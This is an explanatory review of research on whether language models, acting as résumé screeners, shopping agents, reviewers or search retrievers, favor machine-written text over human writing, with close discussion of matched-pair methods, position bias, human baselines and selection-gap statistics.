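# Do language models favor machine-written text over human writing when they make decisions?

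## How a model's preference for machine-written text is tested

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write résumés, product descriptions, scientific papers and essays. Employers, shoppers, reviewers and teachers also use them to judge such texts, so a model often has to choose between human and machine writing. Researchers have begun to test whether models favor the machine-written text, and whether they do so more than people would.

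In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) gave models thousands of pairs of résumé summaries, with one summary in each pair written by a person and the other by a model. They told the models to act as a résumé screener and asked which candidate was stronger. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In one pair printed in the paper, the job seeker asked for a customer service job that would use their "friendly and outgoing attitude" and mentioned a knack for resolving complex network issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a replacement based on the rest of the résumé. Its version describes an "energetic and organized professional" who speaks English and Twi, has worked as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook, and holds a degree from Ohio State University.

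Both summaries describe the same candidate, so neither choice is right. But if a model repeatedly picks the machine's summary across many candidates, the pattern needs an explanation. The evaluator is the model that chooses, and the writer model is the one that wrote or rewrote a text. GPT-4o can be both.

### Where models write and judge

Official surveys cover businesses' use of AI for writing fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses Census Bureau data, reports that about 18% of US firms used AI as of April 2026. Writing or editing was the most common task for generative AI, at 85%. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI and 18% used large language models.

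It is harder to say how often people let a model do the judging. For hiring, the closest official figure comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a British government survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025. Only 16% used AI. Of the businesses that used it or planned to, 26% named human resources as one of the areas, as did 53% of the large businesses in that group. Human resources covers much more than reading résumés, so the share that screened applicants with AI was probably well below these figures. But the survey could not count staff who used a chatbot without telling their employer.

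Bonney and colleagues report that sales and marketing is the most common use of AI among US firms that have adopted it (52%). For shoppers, there is only a broad figure, from a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, about four in ten use chatbots to search for information, which is very different from letting a chatbot choose a product.

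Estimates of AI use in peer review, where researchers judge one another's papers before publication, vary with the group surveyed. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers and found that 53% of reviewers used AI, according to Research Information's *Most peer reviewers now use AI*. IOP Publishing surveyed only physical scientists and found that one in three used it, while 2% said they had AI create a review for them, as UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* reports. In schools, about a third of teachers used AI for work in 2024, and a quarter of those, or roughly one teacher in twelve overall, used it to assess or mark students, according to the OECD. Around 40% of people aged 16 to 24 in the EU use generative AI for learning, according to data.europa.eu.

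Machine-written text is common. Models make judgments less often, and usually with some human involvement. In the DSIT survey, 84% of businesses using AI said that people check its output or contribute to it at least a little. The tests below record what a model picks with nobody checking or contributing to the answer.

### Three effects that look alike

If GPT-4o is the evaluator and picks the GPT-4o summary over the candidate's own, the choice could reflect either of two preferences. One is a *machine-text preference*, a tendency to choose text by any language model over comparable human text, in which case the evaluator would have picked a summary by Llama or Mistral just as readily. The other is *self-preference*, a tendency to choose text the evaluator wrote itself over text from people or other models. Any AI writing tool helps an applicant if the evaluator has a machine-text preference,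 but under self-preference the applicant has to guess which model the employer uses.

A test that only compares the evaluator's own text with human text cannot show whether the evaluator prefers its own writing or machine-written text in general, because both preferences predict the same choice. Separating them requires pairs that include text by another model. Xu and colleagues compared models' own text with text by people and by other models, but they call both results self-preference, so readers have to check which comparison a given number comes from. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had several evaluators judge texts by several writer models, so their study covers machine text in general.

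A reaction to a label is a different matter altogether. Here the judge learns who wrote the text and responds to that knowledge. *Labor market signals* (2026), which reports two field experiments with cover letters, found that recruiters who learn that applicants use language models place more value on good letters written by people. Those recruiters were human, so the result does not carry over to models. It does show that a label can work in favor of human writers even where the unlabeled text might not. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Laurito and colleagues told their evaluators who had written what, so their results concern the text alone. (Whether a model can work out the author from the style is a separate question.)

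### The matched pair and where it comes from

The basic design is older than language models. Labor economists have long run correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for one detail, often the applicant's name, and count the replies. The best-known example is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment, "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" In 2007 Magnus Carlsson and Dan-Olof Rooth published a Swedish version, with identical letters under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. If the applications differ only in the name, the name must be the cause of any difference in replies.

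Xu and colleagues cite the American study as their template, and Laurito and colleagues cite the Swedish one. The method suits language models because their answers cost much less than human evaluation. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, varied names, skills, pay rates and other details across 10,800 invented freelancer profiles. They paired every profile with 16 project descriptions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 combinations, more than an economist could send to real employers.

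To test for a preference for machine-written text, researchers vary the author of a text rather than varying the name, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. They use matched pairs of texts about the same candidate, product or paper that differ only in who or what wrote them. They also have to control length, because evaluators may favor longer answers. Xu and colleagues kept the machine summaries to between 30 and 80 words. When Laurito and colleagues had models write abstracts for scientific papers, the abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones until the researchers set a limit in the prompt.

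Replacing Emily with Lakisha changes only the name on an application, but replacing the author can change every word, and sometimes the facts. In the pair above, the GPT-4o summary mentions a university degree and a second language, and the candidate's own summary mentions neither. Both facts appeared elsewhere in the résumé, but the evaluator saw only the two summaries. An evaluator that picks the machine's version may therefore be picking the applicant who appears to have a degree. Xu and colleagues also ran a version in which the model polished the candidate's existing summary and was told to preserve the experience and qualifications. This keeps the facts in the two summaries more similar, and it is probably closer to what most applicants do.

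The new tests are also less realistic than the correspondence studies, which counted replies from employers who had jobs to fill. The résumé test involves no vacancy, and its prompt does not name a job.

### Reading the score

The simplest result of a matched-pair test is the share of pairs in which the evaluator picked the machine's text. Laurito and colleagues report that share. Xu and colleagues report the *selection gap*, which is the share of choices going to one source minus the share going to the other. If the machine's text wins a share *p* of the pairs, the human text wins 1 − *p*, and the gap is

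*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

An evaluator with no preference has a gap of zero. Adding one to the gap and halving the result gives the share of comparisons in which the model chose its own text. The largest gap that Xu and colleagues report after adjusting for quality is 82 points, for GPT-4o. That gives (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91, so GPT-4o chose its own text over the human text 91 times in 100.

A gap of 82 points means that the evaluator's choices split 91% to 9% in favor of the machine's text, which makes that text about ten times as likely to win. Choosing the machine's text 82% of the time would be a gap of only 64 points. The gap also doesn't mean "82% more likely", although Xu and colleagues use wording of that kind for their gaps. Comparing the two studies requires converting their figures first, since a share of 70% in one is a gap of 40 points in the other.

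### Better text, or a biased judge?

A large gap does not prove bias. Language models write fluently and many people do not enjoy writing about themselves, so a fair judge might well prefer the machine's summary most of the time. To establish bias, researchers have to show that the evaluator prefers machine text more than its quality warrants, but quality can't be measured directly. They work around this in two ways.

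One method compares the evaluator's choices with those of people who judge the same pairs without knowing who wrote which text. Suppose the evaluator picks the machine's text in 70 pairs out of 100 and people pick it in 60. Only the extra 10 points then need an explanation other than a preference that people share. If people also picked it 70 times, the test would give no evidence of bias. Laurito and colleagues infer bias only where models choose machine text more often than people do.

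Two overall shares can match by chance, however, so Xu and colleagues compare the evaluator's choices with people's pair by pair. They calculate how often the evaluator picked the machine text when people judged it better, and subtract how often it picked the human text when people judged that one better. If a hypothetical evaluator picked 95% of the machine texts people preferred but only 30% of the human texts people preferred, the gap would be 65 points. The standard that these two rates should be equal is called *equal opportunity* in the literature on algorithmic fairness.

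The human comparison is the weak point of these tests so far. Laurito and colleagues used 13 research assistants, six for each type of text, and describe the results as preliminary. Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people online, three for each comparison, with 30 pairs apiece. Their task also differed somewhat from the evaluator's. They could open the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it better, while the evaluator was given only the summaries and chose the stronger candidate. Someone could reasonably answer those two questions differently.

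Human choices may not be the right standard for judging a model's choices. People have their own tastes, and some may be tired of a style they associate with chatbots, even when nobody has labeled it. A human baseline can show that models and people disagree, but showing which of them is wrong requires other evidence, such as how the chosen candidates later perform.

The other remedy is statistical. Xu and colleagues measured features of each summary that plausibly go with quality, among them word count, long words, emotional tone and the use of pronouns, along with how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. They then fitted a conditional logistic regression, a model of choices within pairs. In this model the log of the odds that the machine's text wins is

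β₁ + (the weighted differences in the measured features).

If the two texts are equal on every measured feature, the second part drops out and only β₁ remains. β₁ measures how much the evaluator favors its own text beyond what those features explain. For GPT-4o the estimate was 2.305. Raising *e* to that power gives odds of about 10 to 1, which is the 91 to 9 split.

Controls like these need no human judges and work on thousands of pairs, but they adjust only for features that researchers measured. If only one of two summaries mentions a degree, the controls account for that difference indirectly at best, through the score for similarity to the résumé. Controls can also remove too much. If an evaluator favors long words because models write that way, adjusting for long words hides part of the preference being studied. A result is therefore more convincing when the regression and the human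 judges agree.

### Position bias

Many models also have a *position bias*. Given two options, they pick the one in a certain position more than half of the time, regardless of what it says or who wrote it. Laurito and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, chose the first product in 73% of comparisons. GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time but the first scientific paper 47% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose the first paper 40% of the time. Because the bias varies with both the model and the task, measuring it once is not enough.

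If the machine-written text always came first, a model's position bias could be mistaken for a preference for human or machine writing. Xu and colleagues therefore put the texts in random order, and Laurito and colleagues showed each pair twice, once in each order. Both methods give human and machine text the same advantage from position.

It can still hide one. Imagine a model that picks the first option by reflex on 80% of trials. On the other 20% it goes by the content and chooses the machine's text nine times out of ten. In the reflex trials the machine's text comes first half the time, and so it wins half of them. Over all the trials its share is

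0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model chooses the machine-written text in 58% of all trials, which looks like a mild preference. In the trials where the text affected the choice, it chooses the machine-written text 90% of the time. The other trials lower the overall figure, and Laurito and colleagues note that their own averages do not correct for this.

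Test results can be roughly corrected for position bias, but the correction depends on how the bias works. Suppose a model picks the first option 73% of the time and the machine's text 60% of the time, with the order balanced. If the model picks the first option automatically on some trials and judges only the text on the others, the automatic trials make up 46% of the total, and the model picks the machine's text on about 69% of the rest. It seems at least as likely that position decides close calls, while a clearly better text still wins from second place. If position works this way, by shifting the log-odds by a fixed amount on every trial, the same measurements imply a preference of about 63%. Both estimates are higher than the measured 60%.

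## The view that models discriminate against human writers as a class

Laurito and colleagues describe their results as evidence of discrimination against humans. They define a decision-maker as discriminating when its choices have real effects and vary with the candidates' identity but not with anything else that matters to the choice. The standard example is an employer who rejects an application because of the applicant's name.

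The argument depends on the difference between a thing and its description. In these tests the evaluator chooses a product, a paper or a film, and the text is only a way to learn about it. If two advertisements describe the same desk lamp and a model keeps choosing the lamp with the machine-written advertisement, it may be mistaking the style of the advertisement for evidence about the lamp. It may instead have a bare preference for machine authors, which is irrelevant to the task. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely explanation in some cases is a *halo effect*, in which one attractive trait influences the judgment of everything else. On this account, machine prose raises the evaluator's opinion of whatever it describes.

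The argument is stronger for products such as lamps than for papers, because an abstract is a sample of its authors' writing, so a clear abstract is some evidence of a clear paper. Laurito and colleagues made this point in the 2024 preprint of their study.

### What the models chose

The researchers collected 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films with plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models wrote a new text for each item and then acted as evaluators. They were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

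The experiments were designed to keep the facts equal between the human and machine versions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a bare list of features, and the writer model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writer model received the full text without the abstract. The film pairs match less well, because the writer model received only a title and a year and had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training. Its summary could include events that the Wikipedia version leaves out, or get the plot wrong.

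The prompts imitate what someone might type to an assistant. In the preprint's version of the product prompt, the model reads that a client wants a decision and that it must choose one option even if the products are more or less identical. For papers, the model chooses which of two belongs in a literature review that has room for only one. For films, it recommends one to buy. These requests are plausible, but shoppers rarely have to choose between two advertisements for the same item, and the experiments involved no actual purchases.

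The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Item | Writer model | Models | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 point |

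For products, people preferred the sellers' own descriptions by about two to one, while the models preferred the machine's. For papers and films, people also leaned toward the text GPT-4 wrote, but the models favored it more strongly. With GPT-3.5's film summaries, this difference between models and people disappeared and even reversed slightly.

People judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the evidence of bias covers those two writers and not Llama, Qwen or Mixtral.

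Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the public records of 21,828 valid choices and matched every published figure, though the records include only 93 of the 100 papers. All five evaluators favored GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time.

The preference for machine text also doesn't seem to come from sales language. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues gave the writer model two instructions, one asking for an advertisement that would attract buyers and one asking for a plain product listing. On average, the eight evaluators chose GPT-4's text about 83% of the time under both instructions. They chose GPT-3.5's text five or six percentage points less often when it was written as a plain listing. The smallest evaluator in the preprint, Qwen 1.5 4B, barely preferred machine text (50% to 56%), but it also picked the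 first product 68% of the time, which may have hidden a preference.

### Machine text in general, or the evaluator's own?

The claim that models discriminate against human writers as a class requires evidence that they prefer machine text in general, not just their own. Because the same five models wrote and judged the machine text, Żatuchin could compare its win rate when the evaluator had written it with its win rate when another model had. For products, the averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points for the evaluator's own text. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 points for films.

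Chance alone could produce premiums of this size. Żatuchin recalculated the premium for all 120 possible ways of matching writers with evaluators as their "own" models. Across the three types of item combined, the real premium was 1.9 points, and 17 of the 120 arrangements gave one at least as large. The test would have detected a true premium of five points 97% of the time, so a large one is unlikely, although the film results are noisier and therefore less certain. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says that the question bears on its business, but the counts are public, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

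These five models share a preference for machine text, and self-preference adds little or nothing to it. This fits the claim that models discriminate against human writers as a class. However, the models did not favor all machine text equally. They preferred product descriptions by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral only slightly to human ones, but they preferred GPT-4's by a wide margin.

### How much weight the human comparison can bear

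The claim of bias depends on human figures from 13 research assistants, six for each type of item. When a model gave no clear choice, the researchers dropped the answer from the total, but in the preprint they kept the assistants' "no preference" answers. Keeping them lowers the share of human answers that favored machine text, which makes people look less favorable to it than they were.

For GPT-4's product descriptions, the human assistants chose the machine-written version 59 times and the human-written version 138 times, and had no preference 17 times. The machine's share is 59/214, or 28%, of all answers. Leaving out the undecided answers, as the researchers did for the models, gives 59/197, or 30%. The table below repeats both calculations for the other counts in the preprint. It also shows the most favorable case for machine text, which counts every undecided answer as a choice for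 it.

| Item and writer | Machine / human / no preference | Undecided kept in | Undecided left out | Undecided all to machine | Journal figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 59 / 138 / 17 | 28% | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 94 / 185 / 42 | 29% | 34% | 42% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 167 / 88 / 24 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 61% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 114 / 100 / 35 | 46% | 53% | 60% | 49% |

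No single method reproduces the journal's figures. Its 29% for GPT-3.5 products matches the method that includes undecided answers, but its figures for papers fall between those from the first two methods. Its 36% for GPT-4 products matches only the most favorable case, probably by coincidence. The article's main text does not explain how it counted undecided answers. The preprint had no film experiment, so there are no film counts to recompute.

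The result for product descriptions holds however the undecided answers are counted. Even if every undecided assistant had picked the machine's text, the models would still have chosen GPT-4's descriptions 53 points more often than people did, and GPT-3.5's 24 points more often. For GPT-4's abstracts, the difference shrinks from 17 points to about 13 if undecided answers are left out, and to about 10 if they all count as choices for the machine's text. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, it shrinks from 11 points to 7 in the first case and disappears in the second.

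Six people is also a very small sample. If each assistant judged the same number of pairs, and one of them picked machine text 90% of the time instead of 50%, that alone would raise the group's share by almost seven points. Differences of 7 to 13 points could easily be due to who happened to answer the job advertisement, but a difference of 53 points could not.

In their preprint, Laurito and colleagues said the evidence of discrimination was clear for products but inconclusive for papers. In the journal article, which added films and more models, they called the evidence strong overall. Based on the human counts, the preprint's more cautious conclusion about papers still seems right, and the evidence for films is no stronger than the evidence for papers.

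### Style or identity?

The journal also published an exchange about what the result means. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, pointed out that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they might be responding to surface regularities of style rather than to authorship. Yu added that some of the human texts may have been less polished, and that a model trained to imitate effective writing may prefer machine text because it communicates well rather than out of prejudice.

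Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that the human texts were not amateur work. Online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions, and researchers put a lot of effort into abstracts. They accepted that one could describe the result as a reaction to a characteristic "AI style", but said the mistake and the harm would be the same. They also questioned the word "effective", arguing that if machine text works better only on machines, human readers are no longer the standard, which is the risk they had set out to study.

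Proponents of this view are right about the harm. A seller who loses a sale over prose style is harmed whether or not the model identifies who wrote the advertisement. But researchers can test the claim that the bias is based on identity. If evaluators penalized human authorship itself, labeling a text as human-written should hurt its chances.

In the tests that used labels, models favored writing labeled as human. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had AI models choose between human and AI writing on literary style. Without labels, they picked the AI's text about half the time. When a label correctly named the AI as author, the share fell to about 40%, and it was still only 41% when the label called the author "an award-winning AI." When a label wrongly credited a human, the share rose to between 61% and 63%. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language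 Models* tested three models that answer questions from source documents and cite them, and also found that models can lean toward sources labeled as human.

These results make it unlikely that models discriminate against human writers as a class. A model can favor text labeled as human-written and still favor machine-written text when there are no labels. The even split without labels also means that models don't always prefer machine text. The preference may depend on the kind of writing, and literary style is very different from product listings.

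Laurito and colleagues raise another possibility, which would make the word "discrimination" more apt. Human texts sometimes carry traces of the writer's class, nationality or ethnicity, and machine prose mostly lacks them. Models may rate texts lower for these traces, as earlier research on social bias in AI suggests, and so choose machine text more often. The burden would then fall mostly on people who already face discrimination, rather than on humans in general. The researchers suspect a mixture of this and a separate reaction to machine prose, but they can't separate the two effects with their data.

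### The gate tax and the closed market

Laurito and colleagues describe two futures that could follow if the preference were real and widespread. In the more conservative one, AI systems remain assistants. Businesses and institutions use them to sort through large numbers of pitches, and the assistants favor pitches written with the best models. Anyone who wants a fair hearing then has to pay for such a model, a cost the researchers call a "gate tax".

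It would hurt people who cannot or will not pay, and so widen the gap between those with good access to technology and those without. It would also be unfair to those who do pay. They would be spending money to protect themselves from a defect in the judge, and their product would be no better for it. (What such a preference could cost applicants and employers is a separate calculation.)

The experiments offer some support for the idea that access to a better model matters. GPT-4's text won 89% of product choices and GPT-3.5's only 66%, with a similar difference for abstracts, so a seller with the weaker model would have gained much less. But the size of the tax depends on prices. If a free model writes as attractively as an expensive one, the tax nearly vanishes for people willing to use it, though people who prefer to write for themselves would still lose out.

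In the other, more speculative scenario, AI agents, or firms built around them, trade on their own account and keep the best models to themselves. Because each agent favors messages written by other agents, they gradually come to deal mostly with one another, and people without such agents find fewer buyers for their work. Early losses would compound, because someone who misses out on sales has less capital and fewer useful contacts for the next attempt, and a visible difference in results between groups can become a reason for further discrimination.

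An old objection from economics is Gary Becker's argument that in a perfectly competitive market, biased employers earn less than unbiased ones and lose business to them. By the same reasoning, a business whose purchasing agent turned down good offers because of their prose would be at a disadvantage. Laurito and colleagues reply with later economic models in which market frictions or limited rationality allow bias to persist. Both outcomes are possible in theory, and their experiments cannot show which would occur, because each consists of isolated choices with no money at stake and no chance to learn from a bad purchase.

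### Shopping agents and newer models

All five models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Tests of later models use more realistic settings but address somewhat different questions.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store for shopping agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent saw eight products with prices, ratings and review counts, and chose one for a typical person. An AI seller then rewrote the description of one product, using data on its competitors' sales. The rewritten product gained between 2.5 and 6 percentage points of market share on average, depending on the shopping agent. The gain was statistically significant in a quarter of the experiments.

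With eight products on the page, an equal share would be 12.5%, so a few extra percentage points would matter a good deal to a seller. Still, the effect is far smaller than a split of 89 to 11. One likely reason is that the agents could also compare prices and reviews, whereas two advertisements for the same lamp differ only in their prose. The agents did respond to price and ratings, as did those tested in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), whose choices also shifted substantially with psychological nudges. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Allouah and colleagues did not use matched pairs. Their AI seller knew how rival products were selling, which an ordinary copywriter might not, and the original descriptions came from Amazon, where a model may have written some of them.

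The same tests suggest that older findings may not apply to newer models. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares changed substantially, and the agent switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row. A result for GPT-4 from late 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

Wording that carries no information can still sway newer models. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, on a common task for AI agents, choosing a software tool from a directory based on its listing. The experimenters added to listings either praise, such as "world-class", or a specification that a user could verify. The models gave the verifiable claims no more weight than the praise. When a listing also stated a numerical limit in prose, praise made the models more likely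 to choose tools that could not do the job.

That is close to the mistake central to the halo explanation, since the models took a flattering description as evidence of a good tool. The result isn't direct evidence about how models treat human and machine authors, because either can easily write praise. Both models were the small versions, so a larger one might do better.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) tested more directly whether newer models trust machines over people. It asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, how much they trusted algorithms and human experts on various tasks. Only GPT-5 stated significantly more trust in algorithms (p = 0.04), and with six models there is roughly a one in four chance of at least one such result by luck. The study gives no sign of a general preference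 for machines among the newer models, though it asked about advisers rather than prose, and a model's stated trust may differ from its choices.

None of these tests repeats the original comparison, in which people and models judged matched human and machine texts. They show that newer agents respond to wording, sometimes foolishly, but that price and reviews also affect their choices. It is still unknown how often a current model would pick GPT-4's advertisement over the seller's.

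### Search engines that rank machine text higher

Before an assistant can recommend a product or cite a page, a retrieval system has to find it. The system ranks documents by how well they match a query. Older systems count matching words. Newer ones, called neural retrievers, use a language model to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, and rank the documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. These models are much smaller than chatbots and don't write text, but the question of whether they favor machine-written text applies to them too.

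Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named the effect *source bias*. They took two collections of human documents, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia pages, and had Llama 2 rewrite every document with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". They mixed the copies with the originals and ran the usual test queries. In the scientific collection, a neural retriever called ANCE put a relevant machine-written document first for 24.7% of queries and a relevant human one for 15.3%. The researchers express this as a difference relative to the average of the two:

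(15.3 − 24.7) / ½(15.3 + 24.7) = −47%.

A negative value means that machine text ranks higher. All four neural retrievers had negative values on both collections. The word-counting systems mostly favored the human originals, perhaps because people had written the queries too. The bias was stronger in re-rankers, the slower models that many search systems use to reorder the first batch of results. One of them, monoT5, put machine text first about twice as often as human text.

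These pairs are better evidence against the objection about quality than the product descriptions are, because the machine's version is a rewrite of the human one. The researchers also had people compare 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was which. A majority of the judges found the two texts equally relevant to the query in 98% to 100% of pairs, and equally well written in 86% to 90%. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, which is a weakness, but the ratings are so lopsided that it probably matters little.

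A popular explanation is that machine text is more predictable. Researchers measure predictability by *perplexity*,

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ)),

where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to the *i*-th of *n* words, given the words around it. If the model gives every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Text by language models usually scores lower than human text. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different levels of randomness and found that the more predictable versions got higher relevance scores from the retriever.

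They then tried to isolate the causal effect of perplexity on retrieval scores, using a statistical method that predicts a document's perplexity from its source (human or machine). The estimated effect was significantly negative in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. But the method assumes that the source affects the score only through perplexity. If retrievers also respond to some other feature of machine prose, the estimate includes the effect of that feature.

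A later paper, Xion and Nejdl's *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), attributes the bias to training. They noted that earlier studies had tested only finished retrievers, nearly all of them trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries in which people marked the relevant passages. They therefore tested a version of the retriever Contriever that had not been trained on those labels. On the scientific collection, it ranked human text first 27.7% of the time and machine text first 22.7% of the time. After training on MS MARCO, the figures were 24.0% for human text and 31.0% for machine text. Other retrievers not trained on MS MARCO favored human text on some collections and machine text on others. Perplexity, measured with the retriever's own encoder, predicted relevance hardly better than chance.

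In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text on every dataset. Results for the other eight were mixed, and one, BCE, favored human text on most datasets. Making the machine passages longer did not reverse the pattern.

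Human relevance labels could teach a retriever to favor machine text. The passages that people had marked as relevant were, on average, slightly more predictable and more specific in vocabulary than the rest of the collection. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to use fluency as a sign of relevance will score machine text higher, even if it has never seen any in training. Perplexity by itself accounts for very little of this, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.02 and −0.03.

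This is the best evidence so far for something like a halo effect, in which a system learns that good answers tend to have certain surface features and then treats those features as signs of a good answer. It also counts against the idea that machines inherently favor machine-written text, since the preference came from human-supplied labels and was inconsistent before training. Chatbots go through a different and longer training process, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism explains their choices.

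Huang and colleagues reduced the bias in two ways, by balancing the training examples so that fluency no longer separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones, and by removing the corresponding component from the retriever's lists of numbers. A search company might hesitate to use such remedies if they made results worse. *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark study with more than 1,000 experiments, found that better rankings came with more source bias.

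Research on how chatbots choose which of their search results to use is less worrying for human writers. According to Żatuchin's review of the literature, Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models favored their own passages when the prompt concerned style, but not when they had to answer factual questions from the passages.

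## The view that a model favors résumés it wrote itself

In the tests with products, papers and films, models gave their own text little or no advantage over text by other models. But Xu and colleagues conclude that in hiring, a model favors résumés it wrote itself, which helps applicants who happen to use the same model as the employer. In their view, applicants who use a different model are at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than applicants who write without AI.

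Models clearly preferred résumé summaries they had written themselves to those written by people. The evidence that they also preferred their own summaries to those of other models is much weaker, because the result depended on which models the researchers compared.

### The résumés and the evaluators

The résumés came from a public dataset of 2,484 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website. They cover 24 occupations, and job seekers wrote them before language models came into wide use. Xu and colleagues dropped those without a usable summary, which left 2,245. They replaced only the summary, the short passage in which candidates describe themselves, and left the work history, education and skills unchanged. A model that rewrote the whole résumé might invent a job or a degree, and it would then be unclear whether the evaluator chose the résumé for its writing or for the invented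 qualifications.

Each writer model read the rest of the résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The middle half of the human summaries fell in roughly the same range, but the full set varied much more in length, from 3 to 1,216 words. Summaries by GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, ran from 49 to 79 words. A quarter of the candidates had written 32 words or fewer, which leaves little room for qualifications. GPT-4o mini's summaries also contained a number more often than the human ones (49% against 37%), so they may have been more specific.

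Some of the human summaries also have small flaws. The printed example from the customer service applicant has a stray space in the word "analytical". The website or the data collection may have introduced the space, but it is still in the text given to the evaluator.

Nine models then acted as evaluators: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, three sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each chose between the human version of a résumé and a version with a summary the model itself had written. The prompt told the model to judge "relevance, skills, and experience" but didn't name a job against which to judge relevance.

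### Raw and controlled gaps

The study reports two selection gaps. The raw gap is calculated directly from the evaluator's choices. The controlled gap is the regression's estimate of what the gap would be if the two summaries scored the same on every measured feature.

The researchers convert the regression's coefficient for authorship, β₁, into a gap:

gap = exp(β₁) / (1 + exp(β₁)) − 1 / (1 + exp(β₁)).

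The first fraction is the estimated chance that the evaluator picks its own summary, and the second is the chance that it picks the human one. For GPT-4 Turbo, β₁ was 1.616, and exp(1.616) is about 5.03. The chances are then 5.03/6.03 (83%) and 1/6.03 (17%), a gap of 67 points.

The table gives both gaps in points for each evaluator. The last two columns come from a second version of the experiment, in which the model only polished the candidate's own summary.

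| Evaluator | Raw gap | Controlled gap | Raw gap, polished | Controlled gap, polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 82 | 79 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 79 | 93 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96 | 78 | 79 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 72 | 91 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 68 | 88 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93 | 67 | 91 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 28 | 50 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3 | −1 | −11 | −6 |

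Eight of the nine evaluators favored their own summaries, with raw gaps of 26 to 98 points. The 98-point gap means that GPT-4o chose its own summary about 99 times in 100. For the six larger models, the controlled gaps were 67 to 82 points.

That near-unanimity makes the controlled figure harder to trust. GPT-4o picked the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs, and the regression relies on those few cases to estimate what GPT-4o would choose if the two texts were equally good. The reported standard error implies a gap of between 76 and 87 points, and even that range assumes the researchers controlled for the right features. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues reported a controlled gap of 88 points for GPT-4o with the same number of pairs, and in the two-page conference version they gave a range of 68 to 92 points across models. The gap is large in every version,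 but its size depends on how the researchers adjust for quality.

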